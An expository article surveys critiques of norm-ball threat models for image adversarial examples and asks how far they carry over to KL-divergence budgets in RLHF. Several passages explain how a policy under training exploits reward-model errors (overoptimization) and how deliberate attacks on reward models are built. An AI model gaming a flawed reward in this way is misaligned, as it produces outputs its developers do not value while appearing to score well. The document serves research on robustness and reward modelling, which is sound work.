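# Criticism of norm-bounded threat models in image classification, and whether it applies to KL budgets in RLHF

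## Perturbation limits in image classification and in RLHF

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine learning model fail. In the best-known kind, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier then mislabels it. Most research has limited the attacker to small changes, measured by a mathematical distance between the original image and the altered one. From about 2018, critics objected that researchers had chosen this limit for convenience, and that a model that withstands every attack within it may be no safer in use.

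Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's judgements of their outputs, has a broadly similar limit. Training pushes the model towards outputs that score well on an imperfect measure of quality, while a second term in the training objective keeps the model close to the version it started from. If the criticism of the limit on image attacks was justified, some of it may also apply to the limit in RLHF, depending on how similar the two limits are.

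### The attacker's problem

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The definition does not require the input to resemble another input, but much of the literature has used the term for a small change to an example that the model already handles correctly. The paper traces this usage to early image recognition experiments by Christian Szegedy and others.

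In security research, a threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In image classification, the attacker may want a particular error, such as a cat labelled as a dog, or any error. The attacker may know the whole network, or may only be able to submit images and see the labels. The limit on the size of the change to the image is part of what the attacker can do.

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, $x$, and a change to it is another list of the same length, $\delta$. An Lp norm condenses that second list into a single size:

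$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without bound the largest entry swamps the rest, and the L-infinity norm is simply the biggest change to any single number. The norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) the radius goes by the name "perturbation budget", a word that turns up again in RLHF. The attacker's problem is then

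$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $L$, the loss, is a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on $y$.

In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, sets the L-infinity limit for these pictures at 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255 before being rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. Counting only whole steps, each value has 17 options (fewer near pure black or white), which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ different images around a single photograph.

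No attacker can search a set of that size by trial. The usual method follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each value the full 8 steps in its loss-raising direction, all at once. A 3% change to one value makes almost no difference to the classifier, but 3,072 such changes, all chosen to raise the loss, add up. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) preferred projected gradient descent, which makes many smaller changes and, after each, moves any value outside the ball back to its edge. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

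The choice of $p$ matters as much as the choice of $\epsilon$. RobustBench also has an L2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5. Changing every value in an image by 8 steps produces an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, about three and a half times the limit. But the L2 limit lets an attacker change one colour value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

A defender can turn the attacker's problem around and train the network on the worst changes that the attack finds. Mądry and his co-authors wrote the two tasks as one formula:

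$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum over the network's parameters $\theta$ is the defence. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. By 2021 the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard reached 66.56%, though against a different set of attacks.

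### Why the ball was convenient

Calculating those percentages requires the correct label of every attacked image, and the norm ball makes these labels available without further human judgement. The photograph at the centre of the ball comes from a dataset that people have already labelled. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, every other image in the ball shows the same thing, so a changed image has the same label as the original. The $y$ in the attacker's problem is always the label of the starting image.

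Croce and colleagues openly rely on this. They took their values of $\epsilon$ from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Their standard test, which a program can run overnight, applies four attacks in sequence, each to the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and reports the share that survive all four. They had applied it to more than 120 entries by the time they described the leaderboard.

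*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) dropped the norm ball and proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that plainly showed either a bird or a bicycle. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that the model gets wrong and whose correct label is clear to human judges, however the attacker made it. Because such an image has no labelled original nearby, people have to label each one, and an attack counted in the contest only if all the judges agreed on what it showed. The organizers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team because of the human labour involved.

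Another advantage of the ball is that it makes a security claim precise. If the loss stays small for every change inside the ball, no attack within the threat model can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Mądry and colleagues emphasized this. They also presented the ball as a stand-in for what people perceive as similar, and named better notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

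### How RLHF works

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training at OpenAI that already had all the parts relevant here. The training starts with a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for any prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. The model that RLHF starts from is the reference policy, and the trained policy stays close to it. Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whereas developers now mostly start from a model they have already trained to follow instructions.

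The reference policy produces several outputs for each prompt, four in this case, and a human rater picks the best. About 5,000 such comparisons were enough to teach a style of writing (cheerful, or vividly descriptive); for summaries the team collected 60,000. They then fitted a reward model, a network that gives each output a score $r(x,y)$, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{rater picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

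Finally, they copied the reference policy and trained the copy, over two million sampled outputs, to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward for the true reward, which is the value that the developers care about. The reward model was trained on text that the reference policy wrote. As training moves the policy away from the reference policy, the reward model scores text unlike its training data, and its errors grow. Further gains in proxy reward may then lower the true reward, which is called overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and strings of special characters among the symptoms.

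Hence the second term in the objective. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a positive number that the developer sets. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

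To estimate the KL divergence, one samples many outputs from the trained policy, divides each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. Because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the log ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The training code therefore usually applies a divergence penalty at each token and adds the reward at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

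For the cheerful style, Ziegler and his co-authors aimed at a divergence of 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. At that divergence, the geometric mean of the ratio between a token's probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy is about 1.5, and for a whole continuation it is about 22,000. Any particular run of 24 tokens is very improbable to begin with, so a continuation can become 22,000 times as probable and still be improbable. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons.

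KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The average is taken over the trained policy's outputs, so the divergence increases sharply when that policy produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce, and much less when it drops text that the reference policy produces often.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for including the KL term. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the outputs varied. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because the team had asked raters to judge style alone and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a term as of 2026.

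### A penalty and a budget

The formula above subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. This KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy but doesn't limit how far it can move. A KL budget is an upper limit on the divergence, and the policies within that limit form a KL ball around the reference policy. The budget, unlike the penalty, has the same form as the $\epsilon$ that limits an image attacker's perturbation.

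Under a KL penalty, the policy can move any distance from the reference policy if the reward is high enough to offset the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes $\beta$ as the rate at which reward justifies departure from the reference policy. Ziegler and his co-authors scaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's outputs had a standard deviation of one. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summaries of news articles, so one extra standard deviation of reward offset the penalty for 10 nats of divergence. For summaries of Reddit posts, with $\beta$ at 0.03, it offset the penalty for 33 nats. If a flaw in the reward model gives some kind of text an extremely high score, that score can offset the penalty for a very large divergence. A KL budget would impose the same limit on divergence however high the score.

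The OpenAI team noticed that training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$ during training, raising it when the policy had diverged too far and lowering it when the policy had not diverged far enough, by at most 2% per adjustment. The 10 nats for cheerful text and the 6 nats for descriptive text were both targets of this kind. The policy can overshoot such a target for a while, so it is not a hard limit, but it is much closer to a budget than a fixed penalty is.

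In theory penalty and budget lead to the same family of policies. Whether the developer sets a price or a limit, the policy with the highest expected reward has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the reference policy with every output reweighted according to its score. Under a penalty the developer picks $\beta$ and finds out afterwards how large the divergence is. Under a budget the divergence comes first, and $\beta$ takes whatever value just uses it up. Real training runs stop short of this optimum (Ziegler and his co-authors measured a significant gap after two million samples, most of which closed with longer training), so the equivalence is a guide and no more. It does mean that an argument about KL budgets also bears on the many runs that use only a penalty, by way of the divergence at which each run ends.

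### The two limits side by side

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that KL regularization can fail to control a capable agent when the reference policy is only a prediction of how a trusted agent would behave. David Johnston commented on a forum post about the paper that its experimental result "rhymes with adversarial robustness issues". He wrote that an adversary can learn to maximize almost any function while staying within a small distance of a real image, and that here the function is a faulty reward model and the constraint is KL divergence from a base model. He wondered whether checking text at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole, might catch strange outputs with low divergence, since similar methods have helped with images. His comment is brief and reports no test of the idea.

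Gilmer and colleagues had made a more general connection in 2018, in the same paper that criticizes the norm ball as a security model. They call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a metric stops being useful once somebody optimizes for it. Overoptimization of a reward model is another instance. In both cases, a learned function agrees well with human judgement on ordinary inputs, an optimizer searches for inputs that make the function's output extreme, and a limit keeps the search near a trusted starting point.

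| | Image classification | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An image that people have labelled | The reference policy |
| Measure of change | Lp norm | KL divergence |
| Limit | $\epsilon$ | KL budget |
| Region within the limit | Norm ball | KL ball |
| Target of the attack | The classifier | The reward model, with the human rater behind it |
| Attacker | A person or program that searches for errors | The training process |
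| Quantity that the attacker maximizes | The classifier's loss | The proxy reward |
| Successful attack | The classifier gives a wrong label | Proxy reward is high and true reward is low |
| Source of the correct answer | The label of the starting image | Fresh human judgement of the new output |

The training process can be listed as the attacker even though it has no intent to deceive, because an optimizer that maximizes the proxy reward will exploit the reward's errors as readily as it will improve on what the reward measures correctly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports a deliberate attack that uses ordinary reinforcement learning on ordinary RLHF prompts and changes only the reward, so that the policy seeks out responses that the target reward model scores highly and about which reward models are uncertain. The successful attacks then serve as training data for a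 more robust reward model, much as Mądry and his co-authors trained classifiers on perturbed images.

There is some evidence that this kind of hardening reduces policy drift in RLHF. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained reward models by using each to train two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, at two settings of the KL penalty. The policies trained against the hardened reward models tended to have lower divergence per token. One explanation is that part of the usual drift comes from the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, so fewer errors lead to less drift, though the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

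The table does not show that an image is a single point, whereas a policy is a probability distribution. The norm ball contains images, which are the classifier's inputs, so the limit applies to each image the attacker submits. The reward model's inputs are texts, but the KL ball contains policies, and the limit applies to an average over all the prompts and all the texts a policy can produce. A policy well inside the ball may therefore produce a single output far beyond anything the reference policy would plausibly write.

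## The case against norm-bounded threat models

Critics have objected to the norm ball on six grounds. Three of these criticisms (realism, starting point and averaging) concern security, and are much weaker if nobody is attacking the classifier. The other three (similarity, coverage and measurement) concern what a robustness score means, and apply with or without an attacker.

Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2024, but research on norm-bounded attacks continues. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) concerns attacks whose size is measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes to an image. The title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) implies that adversarial examples are still an open problem.

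### Realism

The realism criticism is that real attackers do not have to stay inside the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues arrived at it by asking what attackers of working systems can do, and they sorted the possibilities into five "action spaces", ranging from the most tightly constrained to the unconstrained.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
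| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Someone on a blacklist walks past cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

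The norm ball comes closest to modelling an attacker whose changes must be undetectable, and well over fifty recent defence papers had used it. But Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers face that constraint. Attackers often gain something from subtlety, such as deniability or more time before anyone notices, but if a subtle change fails, they can try an obvious one. Someone pirating a boxing broadcast, for example, can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will tolerate this because they want to see the match.

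The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Such a sign takes expertise to make and may stop working when the light or the viewing angle changes. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is much easier and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues argued similarly that a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines would do better with a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs than with a pattern that fools only software, because a person may review the photograph.

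Many systems also have no person looking at the images. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the example of a service that verifies faces in millions of images. Having a person check them would defeat the purpose of automating the job, so an attacker has no reason to keep a change imperceptible. Borji calls the setting that the perturbation limit has created "somewhat contrived".

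This is a strong argument against the security claims in those papers, though it rests on a 2018 search through examples, and Gilmer and colleagues described their own scenarios as sketches. They allowed that someone might still find a realistic case for the norm ball, but said that researchers should study a variety of action spaces even then. They did not object to work on small perturbations that aims to explain how networks behave or to make them more accurate. The realism criticism therefore applies only to claims that a defence makes a system more secure.

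### Starting point

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random example from the dataset and has to modify it. Critics object that an attacker need not start from an ordinary, correctly classified example. A spammer who puts an advertisement into a picture composes the whole picture to get past the filter. A malware author writes a program that does its job and can alter the code in a vast number of ways without changing what it does. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two defence papers on malware that limited the attacker to changing a few of the features the detector measures in an existing malicious program. They thought it implausible that a malware author would accept that restriction.

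Increasing $\epsilon$ does not address this criticism, because a spam image built from scratch has no original from which to measure its distance.

Some attackers do not need to modify anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. It works against any classifier that makes errors. Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and posted the results on Twitter.

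Many of the surveyed defences increased the error rate on ordinary images, which makes the test set attack easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how common attackers are. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers who stayed within the norm ball were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his coauthors about how much weight to give ordinary errors. He argued that for security, the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near almost any image that an undefended model classifies correctly, even though the images it produces are a tiny share of all possible images. On this view, removing the easiest-to-find errors could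 be worth some loss of ordinary accuracy. This weakens the argument from the test set attack, but it does not address spam or malware, where the attacker has no given image to perturb.

### Averaging

The usual score for a defence is based on the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}}) \neq y\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\delta_{\text{adv}}$ is the most damaging change that the attack found for the image $x$, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if the classifier is wrong and zero if it is right. The search for $\delta_{\text{adv}}$ looks for a worst case, but only inside the ball around a single image. Across images the score is an average. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is therefore an expectation over the data and gives no worst-case guarantee, which is the averaging criticism.

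How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under the standard set of attacks, three percentage points above the previous record. An attacker limited to one random photograph would fail about three times in four. With ten random photographs, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.74^{10}$, or about 95%. An attacker with a copy of the network could test photographs in private and submit only one that works.

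A classifier with a very low average error may still be vulnerable to attack. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that an attacker could reliably find errors near ordinary examples even when the classifier got fewer than one in a hundred million of those examples wrong.

The average error rate is the right measure when nobody is searching for errors, because errors then occur only as often as ordinary inputs trigger them. It is also a reasonable measure for an attacker who cannot choose the input, such as a pirate who has to stream one particular match. The 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues report is still an average over inputs, so the criticism applies to it as much as to the 2018 scores.

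### Similarity

The similarity criticism is that distance in the norm does not track whether images have the same meaning. Images with the same meaning can be far apart, and images with different meanings can be close together.

The first problem is that two images can look almost the same to a person and still be far apart in Lp norm. Moving an image sideways by one pixel, for example, gives each pixel its neighbour's value, which for most images is a large change in any Lp norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Both still plainly showed the same animal as before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance at least 0.87, which are about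 32 and 28 times the limits that RobustBench uses.

Two images at the same distance from an original can also look very different. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows two altered versions of a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits. Their L2 distances from the original are 2.69 and 2.67, and their L1 and L-infinity distances are also nearly equal, but one is almost unrecognizable and the other is easy to read. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a photograph of a goldfinch. A change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

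Some norms are worse than others at reflecting whether two images belong to the same class. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a talk on adversarial examples, Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits with noisy copies. Some digits of another class were closer to the original than its noisy copy was under the L1 norm, the L2 norm, and the L0 norm, which counts the pixels that differ. He called norms "convenient to implement" and preferred L-infinity for assigning one image's label to another.

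Sharif and colleagues tested whether people see the same thing in two images that are close under a norm. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw adversarial examples that the researchers had tried to make imperceptible. A third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the L0 test, a member of the team made this third set by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

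| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to be imperceptible | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, distance of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were about as confident in their answers as people who saw the originals, because the edits had turned one digit into another rather than adding confusing noise.

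For CIFAR-10, though, the L2 distance was twelve times today's RobustBench limit, and the L-infinity distance was about three times the limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. Their results show that a norm ball can contain images with a different meaning, but do not establish whether the smaller balls now in use do.

Bartoldson and colleagues supplied evidence on that point in 2024, for the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and fitted curves that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The researchers then showed people the attacked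 images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would also score only about 90%, because the original label no longer fits roughly one attacked image in ten. For instance, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people shown it.

That contradicts the assumption that the label stays the same throughout the ball. The best network failed on 26% of attacked images, so if the estimate is right, more than a third of its apparent failures may not be failures. The human study was small, and the 10% share is not fixed for a given ball. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool a hardened network also mislead people more easily, so the share may grow as networks improve.

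Tramèr and colleagues examined what happens when developers train a network to be insensitive to changes that matter. They reversed the usual attack, looking for a small change that alters an image's correct label but not the network's prediction. For a given MNIST digit, a program searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. In the L0 version, it then copied over only as many of the differing pixels as needed, about 26 on average in successful attacks. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

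With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the program changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and the researcher changed 88%. The team then tested a network that had been proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under changes of that size. The network gave 96% of the program's images their original label, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people who had looked at the images on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but its guarantee was about the original labels, many of which were wrong for the changed images.

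Hardened networks did worse on these images than an ordinary one. When a change of at most 0.3 had altered the label people gave a digit, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with the same limit never did. The program succeeded on only 21 of 100 digits at that limit, so these percentages rest on few images. But across networks trained with different limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem without removing it. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, but it tolerates much larger changes than photographs do.

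The known alternatives to norms for measuring the distance between images have similar faults. Sharif and colleagues examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and gives identical images a score of 1. Slightly rotating and shifting an image of a horse lowered the score to 0.36. Swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave a score of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 from adding some noise to the original picture.

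Tramèr and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose a distance measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A program could then classify every image correctly with only one labelled example per class, by giving each image the label of the nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, and a defender who had already solved the task would not need the measure.

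This criticism has the most direct experimental support of the six, and the 2024 results strengthened it. It doesn't depend on an attacker, because a network that has learned to ignore a meaningful difference misclassifies the image no matter who produced it. The practical harm without an attacker is less certain. The hardened networks still classified ordinary MNIST digits well, and those digits are so uniform that images like the altered ones may never occur among them.

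### Coverage

The coverage criticism is that robustness gained inside one norm ball does not carry over to other kinds of change. Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, had concluded that it did not seem to. The best defences trained directly on the score and did not appear to help against other threats.

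The most thorough early evidence concerns rotations and shifts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed an attacker to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the classifier as wrong if any of them fooled it. The accuracy of standard networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A person would notice a 30-degree rotation but could still easily recognize the object.

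Those figures are for networks with no special defence, so they show that rotation is a weakness but not that norm-ball training fails to fix it. Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained against L-infinity attacks, and found that robustness to changes in pixel values did not imply robustness to rotations and shifts. When they combined the two kinds of attack, their effects added together. Rotations and shifts needed a separate defence, so the researchers trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then classified each input by a vote over the network's predictions for several transformed copies. On ImageNet this raised accuracy under attack to 56%, compared with 34% for a network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

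Gilmer and colleagues tried a cruder experiment on Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its norm ball. They let the attacker change any pixel not close to the digit's strokes. The digit stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error, with no knowledge of the network. A norm ball big enough to include these changes would also contain images of other digits, so a larger $\epsilon$ would run into the similarity problem.

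Other researchers found the same pattern using different methods. Hameed and György trained an MNIST network against projected gradient descent, which then fooled it on only 7% of test images, but attacks not bound by the L-infinity limit fooled it on all or nearly all of them. In Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, a program repeatedly generated up to 20 altered images and a person picked the ones that looked most like the original. About ten rounds were enough to find images that fooled a classifier, and the method also worked on networks trained for L-infinity robustness. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single type of change that is simple to define is probably not enough.

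*Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against L-infinity attacks is surprisingly effective at improving robustness under other Lp norms. This evidence of partial transfer qualifies the criticism, but those norms all compare two images pixel by pixel, so the result does not extend to rotations or lines. Robustness also does not always survive a small increase in the limit used for training. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

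Coverage matters a good deal even when there is no attacker. Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts could lower accuracy by up to 30%. Objects in real photographs are often tilted or off-centre, but an L-infinity perturbation that raises the loss at every pixel is unlikely to arise by accident. For similar reasons, Borji argues that researchers should look for networks that can handle small perturbations and also blur, shadow, rotation and partly hidden objects.

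### Measurement

To score a defence exactly, researchers would have to find the most damaging change inside the ball around every image. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that solves every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause the model to misclassify some of those images, so the reported accuracy can be too high but never too low. The measurement criticism is that scores depend on the strength of the attack, and that later work has often overturned them.

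Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown, in three papers, to be weaker than their designers reported. A common cause was gradient masking, in which a defence can appear to work because it leaves the attacker no useful gradient to follow, even though the model still makes the same errors. Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker can get round this by building adversarial examples for a different model and using them on the defended one.

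A reader can sometimes detect such a failure from the published numbers. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for a defence that seems to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. An attacker who knows the whole network can never do worse than one who sees only the labels, because the first can ignore the extra knowledge and act like the second. Causing any error also cannot be harder than causing one particular error. If the reported results go the other way, the stronger attack probably got stuck before finding the best change. An evaluation without an inversion may still be unsound, because both attacks may have been weak.

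Replacing the norm ball with something more realistic can make robustness harder to measure. Gradient methods work well inside the L-infinity ball, but Engstrom and colleagues found that for rotations and shifts they often stopped at a poor solution. Trying every combination on a grid was far more effective, and was feasible because each attack had only three parameters. A defender who relied on the usual gradient attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

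Inflated robustness scores are a less serious problem for the standard task than they were in 2018. RobustBench's fixed set of four attacks has made scores comparable, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that a simpler 40-step gradient attack gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher. That comparison used networks trained on attacked images, which do not rely on hiding the gradient. A new kind of defence could still cause all four attacks to overestimate robustness. This matters even if nobody intends to attack the system, because an inflated score is equally misleading to a researcher who only wants to compare two networks. A mathematical proof of robustness avoids the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues showed on MNIST that the label it protects can be wrong.

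## Responses to the criticism, from keeping the norm ball to dropping it

Researchers have responded to these criticisms in three ways. Some keep the norm ball but claim less for it, and study it as basic research. Others still limit the attacker but replace the Lp norm with a distance that better matches human vision. A third group lets the attacker submit any image and asks people to judge the result.

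### Keeping the ball as a research exercise

In his 2018 talk, Goodfellow called the norm ball "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed and observe. He considered the ball a toy game worth playing because the rules were clear and defenders found it so hard to win. He also said that it had no relevance to most practical purposes, and that a workable way to score models in more realistic conditions would be one of the most useful contributions anyone could make.

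On this view, $\epsilon$ does not depend on whether a person would notice the change. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want small perturbations. Ideally they would test a classifier on every possible input, so the radius should be as large as possible without changing the correct label. This answers part of the realism criticism, because if subtlety was never the goal, it does not matter that real attackers don't need it. It does not answer the criticism of the many defence papers that presented their results as security.

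Brown and colleagues estimated that even large norm balls, reaching 16 colour steps from each test image, together contain less than one in $10^{4494}$ of all possible ImageNet-sized images. Their formula gives an even smaller share, about one in $10^{47354}$. Nearly all the other images are meaningless noise that no classifier needs to label, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but it still shows how far working within norm balls is from Goodfellow's ideal.

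Goodfellow argued that the norm-ball game is hard for the defender because the defender moves first, so the attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack. When the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins.

The main argument for keeping the norm ball is that an attacker who may submit anything may also submit the images inside it, so a classifier that fails there will also fail against an unrestricted attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. They consider even this problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, and argue that a field unable to make progress on a carefully defined problem has little hope of making progress on a vaguer one.

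That argument holds if the goal is a classifier that nobody can fool. It is weaker as advice to the developer of a particular product, who may have to deal first with attacks that are much easier to carry out. It also assumes that images inside the ball keep their labels, which is not always true at the usual perturbation limit.

### Results of the exercise by 2026

Croce and colleagues publish a list of the networks they have tested. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 network under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for each year in which the record rose.

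| Year | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

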